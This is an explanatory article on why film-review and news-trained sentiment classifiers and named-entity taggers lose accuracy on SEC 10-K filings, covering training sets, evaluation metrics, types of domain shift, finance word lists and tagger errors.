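# Domain Shift in Pre-trained Text Classifiers: Why Sentiment and Named-Entity Tools Fail on Specialist Documents

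## What do sentiment and named-entity classifiers learn, and what is domain shift?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Two kinds are widely used. A sentiment classifier labels a sentence or document as positive or negative, and sometimes neutral. A named-entity tagger goes through a text word by word, marks the phrases that name people, organisations, places and similar things, and gives each a type. Researchers call this task named-entity recognition (NER). Economists, banks and regulators use both tools on document collections too large to read, including 10-Ks, the annual reports that US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

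Many of these users download a tool that somebody else trained, usually on film reviews or news stories, and its error rate on company filings can be much higher than the rate its makers published. Domain shift is any difference between the training text and the user's text, or in how people label them, that changes a classifier's error rate. The source domain is the kind of text the classifier was trained on, and the target domain is the kind the user applies it to.

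### How a ready-made classifier comes about

In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights until it is good at predicting hidden words in a very large amount of unlabelled text. Google's BERT, released in 2018, was pre-trained on English Wikipedia and thousands of books. Pre-training produces an encoder, a network that turns each word in a passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. This stage does not train the network to classify sentiment or identify names.

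In fine-tuning, developers put a small classifier on top of the encoder and train the two together on labelled examples of a single task. The encoder already carries a good deal of general information about English, so this stage needs far less data than training from scratch, as Lemberger and Panico (2020) explain in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. For each class $k$ the top layer computes a score $z_k$ from the text $x$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

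$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

A widely downloaded sentiment classifier, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, shows how little training the second stage can involve. Hugging Face is a company that hosts models for download, and DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. The developers made three passes over the labelled data, 32 examples at a time, and capped every input at 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

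Take a sentence of the sort that fills a 10-K, with an invented company: "Marlow Tools Inc. closed its Ohio plant in March." The sentiment classifier returns a label and a probability, say NEGATIVE with 0.97 (an illustrative figure). An entity tagger returns a tag for every word. These are the correct tags under the rules of two common training sets:

| Word | CoNLL-2003 types | OntoNotes types |
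|---|---|---|
| Marlow | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| Tools | I-ORG | I-ORG |
| Inc. | I-ORG | I-ORG |
| closed | O | O |
| its | O | O |
| Ohio | B-LOC | B-GPE |
| plant | O | O |
| in | O | O |
| March | O | B-DATE |

B marks the first word of an entity, I a later word of the same entity, and O a word outside any entity. The rest of the tag gives the entity's type, such as GPE ("geo-political entity") for countries, states and cities. Software then joins each B word with the I words that follow it, so it treats "Marlow Tools Inc." as one organisation.

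### The usual training sets

The DistilBERT classifier was trained on SST-2, which comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To build the treebank, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, started with 10,662 snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They used a parser to split every sentence into its grammatical phrases, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate all 215,154 phrases. Three workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive, and saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the review would not influence the rating. One sentence reproduced in *SentiWords* (2015), "One of the finest, most humane and important Holocaust movies ever made", scored +0.97.

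The two-class version usually treats ratings up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 as negative and ratings from 0.6 as positive, and discards those in between (*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, 2017). This removes about a fifth of the sentences and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development (checking progress while building a classifier) and 1,821 for testing. Some papers report larger training sets because the rated phrases can also serve as training examples. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) list 67,000 training items in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks through which many people obtain SST-2, and *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) reports 98,794.

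Discarding neutral examples matters for filings because a classifier with two outputs has to call a statement of accounting policy either positive or negative. Fine-tuning also teaches the classifier incidental patterns that accompany praise in the training text. Hugging Face warns that the classifier gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but 0.08 when the country is Afghanistan, although neither sentence expresses an opinion. A 10-K that lists the countries where a company operates gives the classifier many chances to make this kind of error.

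The standard set for entity taggers is CoNLL-2003. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, describe how it came about: the English part consists of Reuters news stories, and people at the University of Antwerp tagged the names by hand. There are four types: persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class that takes in adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally. The training portion has 946 articles and about 204,000 tokens. All of it, together with the development portion, comes from ten days at the end of August 1996. (In the original files B appears only where two entities of one type stand side by side; later practice mostly puts it on every first word.)

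OntoNotes is larger and draws on a wider range of sources. Its English text includes 625,000 words of news, 300,000 of web text, 200,000 each of broadcast news and broadcast conversation, and 120,000 of telephone calls (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, 2013). Of its 18 entity types, 11 are for names and 7 are for values such as dates and percentages, according to *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022).

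Its labels are less reliable than its reputation suggests. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024) note in *Annotation Errors and NER* that the annotators marked the names in a single pass. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala changed the boundaries or type of about 8% of all entity mentions, and they do not claim to have found every mistake. Most of the changes were to boundaries. For instance, many annotations include "the" in "the White House", which the guidelines exclude. Three NER tools gained an average of 1.23% in F-score when trained and tested on the corrected data. For CoNLL-2003, the paper cites an earlier check that found 3.76% of the entity labels wrong overall and 7.45% in the test portion. So a small part of any published error rate comes from mistakes in the labels.

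Financial PhraseBank is the closest of the four to company filings, though it still differs from them. For *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) drew about 5,000 sentences from English-language news on companies listed in Helsinki, after discarding sentences with no term from their financial lexicon. Three researchers and thirteen business-school master's students sorted the sentences into positive, negative and neutral. They had to judge as an investor would, by the likely effect on the share price, and to label sentences with no economic relevance neutral, however positive they sounded. For example, "Profit of the accounting period was EUR 0.3 mn" is neutral, while "Profit fell by 33% from the third quarter" is negative.

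Five to eight annotators labelled each sentence, and the majority vote decided its label. The resulting set has 4,840 sentences, of which 59.4% are neutral, 28.2% positive and 12.5% negative. On 150 sentences that all sixteen annotators labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 74.9% of the time on average. They almost never confused positive with negative (98.7% agreement), but they agreed only 75.2% of the time on positive against neutral, which Malo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling good news from "company glitter". Such language is common in 10-Ks. The set remains the most widely used benchmark in the field, according to Bisharat and Hean (2026) in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*.

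### How to score a classifier

Hugging Face reports 91.3% accuracy for its DistilBERT classifier on the SST-2 development set, against 92.7% for a full-size BERT. Accuracy is the share of items that get the right label, and it hides which mistakes the tool makes. A confusion matrix shows them. Hugging Face also publishes a second evaluation on the same 872 sentences, with an accuracy of 0.911 (slightly below the headline figure), a precision of 0.898 and a recall of 0.930. Only one set of counts fits the published decimals:

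| | Classifier: positive | Classifier: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 413 | 31 | 444 |
| Truly negative | 47 | 381 | 428 |
| Total | 460 | 412 | 872 |

Precision is the share of the tool's positive calls that are right: 413 of 460, or 89.8%. Recall is the share of true positives that the tool finds: 413 of 444, or 93.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

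which comes to 91.4%. Because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, a tool cannot earn a good F1 by calling everything positive. The same sums for the negative class give a precision of 92.5%, a recall of 89.0% and an F1 of 90.7%.

There are two ways to average F1 across classes. The macro average weights each class's F1 equally, which gives 91.0% here. The micro average pools the counts from all classes before computing F1, so common classes weigh more. When every item gets exactly one label and all classes are included, micro F1 equals accuracy, here 91.1%. The two averages are close because SST-2 has about as many positive as negative sentences.

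Micro and macro F1 diverge when some classes are much more common than others. A program that labelled every PhraseBank sentence neutral would have a micro F1 of 59% and a macro F1 of about 25%. The gap is smaller for real tools. For FinBERT-Tone, a BERT-type model for financial text, Bisharat and Hean report F1 scores of 83.8% on positive, 90.6% on negative and 94.7% on neutral sentences. The macro average is 89.7%, while accuracy is 91.7%, because the model does best on neutral sentences, which make up most of the data.

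Entity taggers are scored per entity, and under the CoNLL-2003 rules an entity counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both exactly right. A tagger that marks "Marlow Tools" instead of "Marlow Tools Inc." gets one false positive and one false negative. The official score is a micro average over all four entity types, so a tagger can score well while doing badly on a rare type.

### What a 10-K contains

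The SEC sets the contents of a 10-K item by item. Part I describes the business, risk factors, properties and legal proceedings. Part II contains management's discussion and analysis of the year's results, then the audited financial statements with their long notes. Part III covers directors, executive pay and share ownership, and Part IV lists exhibits, such as loan agreements and a list of subsidiaries.

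A film review gives one person's opinion, and the review sentences in the Stanford treebank average about 20 words. A news story reports on somebody else. In a 10-K, the company writes about itself, lawyers and auditors check the wording, and readers can sue over it. The risk factors list what might go wrong, whether or not anything has. Companies repeat much of the text almost unchanged from year to year. Filings also define their own terms. After the first page, the filer is usually "the Company" or "we", and a bond issue is "the Notes".

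### Domain shift in terms of probability

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its correct label. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define a domain as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible labels, and a probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over pairs of the two. Domains differ if any of these differs, so a move from two sentiment classes to three is already a change of domain. The distribution splits in two ways:

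$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how common each text is, $p(y \mid x)$ describes which label a given text should get, $p(y)$ describes how common each label is, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes what texts with a given label look like. Training minimises the classifier's average error on examples from the source distribution $p_S$, but the user cares about its average error under the target distribution $p_T$. If a kind of sentence almost never occurs under $p_S$, mistakes on it barely add to the training error, and the classifier's behaviour there depends largely on what it happened to learn in pre-training.

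Covariate shift means that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A film critic and an investor would both read "Net sales deteriorated owing to unfavourable currency translation" as bad news, but hardly any film review contains words like these. Kouw and Loog describe similar differences in vocabulary between financial news and biomedical abstracts, and between praise for books and praise for electronic gadgets.

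Label shift, which Lemberger and Panico call prior shift, means that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose that one sentence in ten in a risk-factor section is positive, compared with one in two in SST-2, and that the classifier keeps the recall and false-alarm rate from the matrix above. Among 1,000 sentences, it correctly labels 93 of the 100 positive ones and mislabels 99 of the 900 negative ones as positive. Accuracy falls only from 91% to 89%, but precision falls from 90% to 48%, so more than half of the sentences labeled positive are negative.

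Lemberger and Panico give the correction for this case:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,p_S(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,p_S(y' \mid x)}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

With the proportions above, $w$ is 0.2 for positive and 1.8 for negative, so a stated probability of 0.9 for "positive" falls to 0.5. The formula is valid only if $p(x \mid y)$ is unchanged. The proportions of entity types vary just as much between kinds of text. By the counts in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017), organisations make up 43% of the person, location and organisation names in OntoNotes newswire and 8% of those in its telephone calls.

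Concept shift means that $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same words deserve a different label. "The outcome is unpredictable" is praise in a review of a thriller and a warning in the "Legal Proceedings" section of a filing. Textbook definitions add that $p(x)$ stays fixed, which never holds between reviews and filings, but the change of label causes the errors. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) links this shift to classes that people define relative to a frame of reference. PhraseBank sets such a frame by instructing annotators to judge as investors.

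Annotation rules alone can produce concept shift. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small detector of entity mentions and ran it on 13 benchmarks without further training. Its recall averaged 88%, but was only 42% on ACE 2005. They trace the gap to the ACE rules, which include the determiner in "the president" and also count pronouns as mentions. A similar question arises in a 10-K, where "the Company" is not a name under newswire rules but is the entity an analyst most wants to track.

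These shifts can occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a model in which covariate shift and label shift happen one after the other, and notes criticism of assuming only one of them. That criticism applies to filings, which differ from the training data in vocabulary, in their mix of labels, and in the correct labels for some words. Correcting for label shift alone will therefore leave the errors caused by the other two differences.

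## Why does a sentiment classifier misread an annual report?

Finance researchers ran into domain shift before neural classifiers existed. Their first tool was the dictionary method, in which a program counts the words in a document that appear on a list of negative words and uses their share of the text to measure its tone. A word list is not trained, but it still has a source domain because its compiler had some kind of text in mind. Much of the detailed evidence on misread filings concerns word lists because researchers can look up exactly which words produced a score.

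### Words that change polarity

Many finance researchers borrowed a list of 2,005 negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) expanded the list to 4,187 words by adding plurals and other inflected forms. They then counted those words in 50,115 annual reports (Form 10-K) filed from 1994 to 2008, which contained about 2.5 billion words. They judged that 73.8% of the negative matches came from words that are not usually negative in a financial document.

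Seven words (tax, costs, loss, capital, cost, expense and expenses) produced more than a quarter of all hits, and only "loss" is normally bad news. "Liabilities", "board", "foreign" and "vice" are also among the most frequent hits. In a 10-K, "vice" mostly appears in "vice president". The 73.8% figure depends on Loughran and McDonald's own judgement of which words are negative, but few readers would disagree with them about words like these.

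The errors can also distort comparisons within a filing. The median share of Harvard negative words is 3.84% for the whole 10-K and 4.79% for management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), which makes managers seem gloomier when they explain the year's results. On Loughran and McDonald's finance word list, the shares are 1.36% and 1.43%. The gap is probably larger on the Harvard list because managers talk more about costs and expenses in the MD&A.

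Loughran and McDonald treat words like "costs", which turn up in every industry, as noise, and worry more about words that mark a particular industry. "Mine" is the most common Harvard negative word in the filings of coal and precious-metals companies, and it made up over a quarter of the negative words counted in the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Crude" ranks seventh among oil companies, "cancer" ranks tenth among drug makers, and "tire" is in the top 20 for the car industry. An analyst who found that negative filings go with some outcome might have found a pattern among oil companies instead.

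Loughran and McDonald's replacement list has 2,337 negative words. To build it, they examined every word that occurs in at least 5% of the filings, considered how companies most likely use it, and added inflected forms. About half of the words are also on the Harvard list. The rest include "litigation", "restated", "misstatement" and "felony". On average, 3.79% of the words in a 10-K are negative according to the Harvard list, compared with 1.39% according to the new one, and only the new measure was related to stock returns around the filing date.

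Some words have no fixed polarity even within finance. Loughran and McDonald point out that "increase" and "decrease" mean opposite things before "revenues" and before "costs". Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets*, made this dependence explicit. They took sentences from the 10-Ks of two manufacturers, 3M and Mativ, and gave each a label towards a particular target: debt, earnings per share or sales. Debt that "decreased $6.4 million" is positive, and sales that "decreased 14 percent in Mexico" are negative. In another sentence the number of shares outstanding "declined", which is good news because it raises earnings per share, yet "declined" is on the finance list of negative words. (An OpenAI model assigned the labels. People checked its work only on one company's earnings calls, where they agreed with it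 more than 97% of the time.)

### Why a dictionary made for finance still fails

Loughran and McDonald built their list to score whole filings. Azimi and Agrawal (2021), in *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?*, tested it on single sentences. They labelled 9,500 sentences from 10-Ks by hand as negative, neutral or positive, without information on the company, the date or the market's reaction. For the dictionary method, they called a sentence positive if it had more positive than negative list words, negative if it had fewer, and neutral if it had equal numbers of each. The table gives the results as shares of all 9,500 sentences.

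| | Labelled negative | Labelled neutral | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: negative | 17.1% | 28.0% | 0.9% |
| Dictionary: neutral | 4.2% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| Dictionary: positive | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.4% |

Azimi and Agrawal report that the finance dictionary was 45% accurate, although the correct cells in their table add up to 49%. Both figures are below the 68% that a program would score by calling every sentence neutral. On the PhraseBank news sentences, Bisharat and Hean measured 64% accuracy for the finance dictionary, slightly above the 61% for calling everything neutral. Two general-purpose dictionaries scored 54% and 57%.

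The dictionary does worse on this sample than it would on an ordinary page of a 10-K. Azimi and Agrawal wanted enough opinionated sentences to train on, so they chose 5,000 of the 9,500 sentences for containing a word from the positive or negative list and drew only 2,000 entirely at random. Many randomly drawn sentences contain no word from either list, and the dictionary would correctly label most of those neutral.

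Azimi and Agrawal compared the dictionary with two classifiers trained on their own labels. The first, Naive Bayes, combines the frequencies of each word in positive, neutral and negative sentences, ignoring word order. The second, a recurrent neural network, reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward. Its word vectors came from 7.5 billion words of 10-K text. They trained the network on 8,000 of the labelled sentences and kept 1,500 for testing.

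| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Precision, positive class | Recall, positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance dictionary | 45% | 46.1% | 25% | 68% |
| Naive Bayes | 78% | 66.9% | 43% | 47% |
| Network trained on 10-K text | 90% | 84.5% | 80% | 69% |

The network's precision and recall appear to have been calculated on the training sentences, but the published shares for the 1,500 test sentences give nearly the same result, with 79% precision and 70% recall. So even the best of the three missed about three in ten positive sentences.

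Naive Bayes, like the dictionary, ignores word order, yet it was right far more often. The largest gain in accuracy therefore came from training on labelled sentences of the right kind, from which the classifier learned, among other things, that most 10-K sentences are neutral. Using word vectors and word order raised accuracy from 78% to 90%. However, the network needed many labelled sentences. It reached 79% with 1,000 training sentences and 85% with 3,000.

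The dictionary is also less reliable on single sentences than on whole filings. A sentence may contain only two or three words from the dictionary's list, so one misleading word can decide the label. Over a whole filing, some of these mistakes cancel out, but not all. Across 62,726 filings, the correlation between the dictionary's share of negative words and the network's share of negative sentences was only 0.56.

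### Neutral text and boilerplate

Neutral sentences account for about four in five of the dictionary's errors. Many of them state an accounting policy, and policies on accounting for bad events use the words on the finance list. "Loss", "losses" and "impairment" alone make up 18% of that list's hits in 10-Ks. One sentence that Azimi and Agrawal labelled neutral explains when a company must test its goodwill and how it would measure an "impairment loss". It contains four negative hits, although nothing has gone wrong at the company. Another begins "Our critical accounting policies are as follows" and lists an "allowance for doubtful accounts".

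Positive words mislead in the same way. A merger agreement may define a "Superior Proposal", meaning a better offer from a rival bidder, and the dictionary counts "superior" as praise. In a loan agreement, "Advances" are sums the lenders have paid out. When a steel company says that certain alloys suit environments demanding "exceptional hardness", it is describing the product.

A two-class classifier of the SST-2 type has no correct label for any of these sentences. Azimi and Agrawal's network classified on average 12% of the sentences in a filing as negative and 5% as positive, which leaves 83% neutral. If those shares are about right, a two-class classifier that labeled every positive and negative sentence correctly would still mislabel five sentences in six, and any tone score computed from its output would mostly reflect how it split the neutral ones. Some users treat probabilities near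 0.5 as neutral, which is unreliable because the classifier was fine-tuned without neutral sentences and never learned to give them middling probabilities.

Boilerplate adds sentences that are nearly identical from one company to the next. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most 10-Ks have contained Exhibit 31.1, in which the chief executive certifies the report. The standard wording includes "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud", and a company with no accounting problems files the same words as one under investigation. Before counting words, Loughran and McDonald deleted all exhibits and every table in which more than a quarter of the characters were digits (*Internet Appendix*, 2011). They kept the other tables because some companies put their whole text inside table tags.

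Including the exhibits did not change Loughran and McDonald's main conclusions, plausibly because a fixed block of text moves every company's score in the same direction. But it moves the score of a short filing further, and this matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how negative one filing is. Filings vary widely in length. The dataset behind *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) contains annual reports of more than 700 pages, which alternate between narrative, regulatory boilerplate and financial tables.

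### Bad news in positive words

Companies often describe bad news by negating positive words, as in "did not benefit", but rarely describe good news by negating negative ones, as in "not downgraded". Loughran and McDonald noticed this pattern and included a list of 353 positive words more for symmetry than because they expected it to work. They also did not count a positive word as positive if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" occurred among the three words before it.

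The rule suits film reviews, where "not good" is a typical negation, but Azimi and Agrawal's examples from 10-Ks show how little it detects in a filing. In "There can be no assurance that we will be successful", the word "no" comes six words before "successful", too far away for the rule to apply. Other negative sentences contain no negation. In one, competitors "may achieve greater acceptance in the marketplace than our company". Both "achieve" and "greater" are on the positive list, but the sentence is negative because the benefit goes to competitors.

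Good news can also contain negative words, as in "These agreements released all legal claims against us" and "In 2003, we reduced bad debt expense by $0.4 million versus 2002."

The table of dictionary errors suggests that hidden negation is a smaller problem than neutral sentences labeled positive, though it gets a good deal of attention in this literature. Of every 100 sentences that the dictionary labeled positive, 25 were positive, 63 were neutral and 12 were negative. The 12 still matter because the label reverses their meaning, and they cluster in risk factors and other passages about what might go wrong.

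Some passages imply bad news that their wording does not express. In *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures*, Rutherford, Chueykamhang and colleagues (2025) studied Form 56-1, the annual report that companies listed in Thailand must file. They open with the example of a company that calls a large cut in its workforce a "strategic realignment". In one risk section, an advertising company reports that its customers cut their budgets during the political crisis of 2013 and 2014, but it predicts only a small effect on itself and presents its move into new media and foreign markets as an opportunity. Rutherford and colleagues count this passage as negative because an investor may see a company under pressure.

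Four annotators with a background in economics labelled 11,702 paragraphs under written guidelines. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 for sentiment. Rutherford and colleagues then fine-tuned WangchanBERTa, a BERT-type model pre-trained on Thai text, on 70% of the paragraphs. The model labelled 77% of the test paragraphs correctly, compared with 72% for a model that used only word counts. Because the training and test paragraphs come from the same kind of report, domain shift can explain little of the remaining 23%. Some of the errors probably come from the labels, because annotators had to infer what a company would rather not say. One of the published examples, about a solar farm with stable cash flow and government support, could just as reasonably be labelled positive.

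There is still little evidence from annual reports in languages other than English. Bisharat and Hean cite a 2026 study by Jang and Wu, who found that large language models can analyse sentiment in non-English MD&A sections.

### Whose view the label records

In the mistakes described so far, a careful person would have labelled the sentence differently. A classifier can also label a sentence correctly by the standard of its training data and still be wrong for an investor, because the training labels measure something other than what the investor needs to know.

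For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators labelled SST-2 sentences by whether they conveyed the author's positive or negative evaluation, and marked factual sentences with no evaluation as "no sentiment". By that rule, a sentence reporting a 14% fall in sales in Mexico carries no sentiment, because the company expresses no feeling about the number. Gyawali and colleagues label the same sentence negative. This is concept shift, because the text is the same but the labelling question has changed, and more training on film reviews cannot remove it.

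The author's feelings would in any case be a poor guide to a 10-K, because a company seldom expresses a low opinion of itself.

Finance researchers also disagree about what counts as positive or negative. Loughran and McDonald argue that "felony" remains negative even in the phrase "whose felony conviction was overturned", while Azimi and Agrawal label sentences about dismissed lawsuits positive. Rutherford and colleagues' annotators labelled 38% of their Thai training paragraphs positive, compared with only 8% of Azimi and Agrawal's sentences. Paragraphs and sentences are not comparable units, and the Thai paragraphs come from selected sections, but a gap this large suggests that labelling rules also contribute. Anyone who uses a classifier trained on one of these datasets also adopts its definition of positive.

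The definition of sentiment also depends on the unit of text. Azimi and Agrawal labelled sentences because a paragraph may contain both good and bad news, which would make a single label misleading. A sentence can also contain both. Gyawali and colleagues label as neutral a sentence reporting that sales grew in two of 3M's businesses and declined in two others.

### Film-review classifiers and filings

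Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, running a film-review classifier on 10-K sentences that people have labelled. The case against using such a classifier on annual reports therefore rests on indirect evidence.

In 2005, Anthony Aue and Michael Gamon reported in *Customizing Sentiment Classifiers to New Domains* that sentiment classifiers trained on one kind of text did poorly on others, in tests that included film reviews. In *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), a RoBERTa sentiment model, which is a BERT-type model, labelled 61% of PhraseBank sentences correctly, against 89% for FinBERT, a model adapted to finance. RoBERTa did worst on neutral and positive sentences, with F1 scores of 60% and 56%. The gap between the two models probably overstates the benefit of adaptation because, as Bisharat and Hean warn, developers fine-tuned several finance models on PhraseBank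 itself. PhraseBank also consists of news, and filings may be harder. Gyawali and colleagues gave four large language models the same task on earnings calls and on 10-Ks, and all four did worse on the 10-Ks, by 2 to 13 percentage points when the prompt contained similar labelled examples.

The word-list findings apply only partly to a neural classifier. Its vector for "vice" depends on the neighbouring words, so "vice president" is unlikely to cause an error, and it can in principle connect "no assurance" with "successful" six words later. The lack of a neutral class and the different meaning of the label still affect the classifier fully, because both come from the training data. Industry words remain a partial problem. An encoder can tell a gold mine from a land mine, but fine-tuning on film reviews may still have given "cancer" a negative association, as it did with Afghanistan.

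### Drift over time

A classifier trained on financial text can also lose accuracy as the text changes over time. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, measured this loss on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They collected 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 that the writers had marked as bullish or bearish. When they trained a new BERT classifier on each month's posts alone, its F1 averaged 72.5% on posts from the same month and 67.8% on posts from the next. Most of the loss was on bearish posts, the minority class, whose F1 fell from 53.5% to 45.2%.

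Training on all past months cut the average loss to 1.2 points, but that classifier started lower, at 67.4%. FinBERT lost about as much as BERT, so financial pre-training did not reduce the loss.

Guo and colleagues trace part of the drop to company names. The 30 words that mattered most to a simpler word-based classifier included "caterpillar", "kellogg" and many stock symbols. These words predict sentiment only while investors feel the same way about the company. Social network posts change faster than filings, so these figures are a poor guide to how much performance a 10-K classifier loses in a month. But a classifier trained on any financial text could come to depend on company names.

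Filings change more slowly, and partly because companies choose their words with care. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, asked whether the words on Loughran and McDonald's lists still carry the sentiment that the lists assign them. For each year they trained a separate set of word vectors, in which words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. They then scored every list word $i$ in year $t$:

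$$\text{intensity}_{i,t} = \cos(v_{i,t},\, c_{\text{same},t}) - \cos(v_{i,t},\, c_{\text{opposite},t})$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is the word's vector, $c_{\text{same},t}$ is the average vector of the words on its own list, and $c_{\text{opposite},t}$ is the average for the other list. Both averages leave out ambiguous words. The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions, so a negative word scores high if companies use it in the same contexts as other negative words. Its score falls as its contexts become more like those of positive words.

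In 10-Ks filed from 1997 to 2018, negative words lost intensity relative to the same words in financial news and, from 2003, in managers' answers in earnings calls. Positive words showed no significant difference. Over the same period, the share of negative words in 10-Ks rose by 85%, and the share of sentences that mix positive and negative words rose by 103%. So a rising dictionary count of negative words does not show that companies' prospects got worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that worry about lawsuits may have led companies to disclose more bad news, and that managers increasingly surround it with positive words.

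They also found that the negative words had less intensity after 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published their list, and took this as a sign that managers know which words the algorithms count. The evidence is weak, because the test compares average scores before and after 2011, and a steady decline that began in the 1990s would give the same result.

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence because it compares companies with one another. Companies with more machine readers, judging by automated downloads and by investors who use AI, reduce the negative tone that algorithms would pick up. The paper supports this link with two events, the publication of the 2011 list and the release of BERT in 2018. The result is compatible with the rising count of negative words, since that count describes all filings over two decades, while the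 paper explains why some companies use fewer such words than others. The result also means that a widely used classifier's error rate can rise after its release even if the classifier doesn't change, because companies have a reason to learn which wording it scores as negative.

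## Why does a named-entity tagger miss names in company filings?

Taggers make far more mistakes on filings than on news, even though finding names looks easier than judging tone. Two investors may disagree about whether a settled lawsuit is good news, but both will agree that 3M is a company. In a 2007 test, the tagger that did best on ordinary news stories found 94% of the names there, but only 58% of the names in 10-Ks.

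### Five taggers on the 10-Ks of eight companies

Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007), in *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem*, ran that test on the 2003 10-Ks of eight Fortune 500 companies, forty business stories from the web about the same companies, and ten general news stories from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The web stories let them vary length and jargon while keeping the subject the same.

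They ran five taggers. Two used hand-written rules, and two were statistical taggers trained on news stories from MUC-6, a 1995 name-tagging competition. The fifth was their own rule-based tagger, which they had earlier tuned on 10-Ks. Licences kept them from naming the other systems, so they named all five after Disney heroines. They wrote the answer key under the MUC-6 rules, converted every tagger's output to fit those rules, and gave partial credit for a name with the right type but the wrong boundaries, or the reverse. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for people, organisations and places combined.

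| Tagger | Method | 10-Ks | 10-Ks, short names optional | Business news | General news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocahontas | Rules | 61.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 94.3 |
| Belle | Rules | 36.4 | 42.8 | 73.5 | 68.5 |
| Jasmine | Statistical | 42.7 | 46.2 | 69.1 | 74.5 |
| Mulan | Statistical | 52.6 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 84.9 |
| Ariel | Rules, tuned on 10-Ks | 74.5 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 90.4 |

The taggers scored 36% to 75% on the 10-Ks, 69% to 80% on business news and 68% to 94% on general news. The four untuned taggers differ considerably in design and quality, yet each scored 32 or 33 points lower on 10-Ks than on general news. The sample is small and the tools are old, but the drop is too large and too consistent to be a chance result of using only ten news stories.

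### What makes a 10-K hard to tag

Filings shorten names differently from news stories. A journalist shortens 3M Corporation to "3M", while a 10-K shortens it to "the Corporation". Vilain and colleagues had tuned Ariel to tag these short forms, but the other taggers caught only some of them. To measure the effect, Vilain and colleagues rescored the 10-Ks with the short forms optional, so taggers weren't penalized for missing them. The untuned taggers gained between 3.5 and 6.9 points, at most about a fifth of their loss.

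Label shift also plays a part. Organisations make up 70% of the names in the 10-Ks, 65% in the business news and 29% in the general news, and taggers usually do worse on organisations than on people and places. The changed mix explains a good part of a weak tagger's drop in score, but very little of a strong one's. On general news, Pocahontas scored 90% on organisations, 99% on people and 98% on places. Averaging those scores in the proportions of a 10-K gives about 92%, only 2 points below its overall score on general news. Jasmine scored just 48% on organisations, and the same calculation lowers its overall score from about 70% to 57%. These figures are rough because F1 scores do not average exactly.

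The organisations in a 10-K must also be harder to recognise, because Pocahontas's score on organisations alone fell from 90% on the general news to 62% on the filings. The organisations in the general news were mostly government bodies and similar groups, such as "Congress" and "Hamas", which developers can put on a list. Companies keep coining new names, and no list covers every subsidiary and supplier.

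Taggers rely heavily on words such as "Inc." to recognise company names. When Vilain and colleagues examined the organisations that Ariel had missed, they found that the absence of any such word contributed to 81% of the misses. They report this figure in discussing business news, where web writers often omit "Inc." A 10-K gives the filer's full legal name on its cover, so the same weakness is more likely to affect the customers and competitors that a filing mentions by a short name.

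Many older taggers have trouble with long documents because they work in two passes. The first marks names that have clear evidence, and the second marks every other occurrence of the same words. The second pass recovers names that have no clue nearby, but it also repeats the first pass's mistakes wherever the same phrase recurs. For illustration, suppose a tagger has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each distinct capitalised phrase as a name. The chance of at least one mistake is then 18% in a news story with 20 such phrases and 95% in a 10-K with 300.

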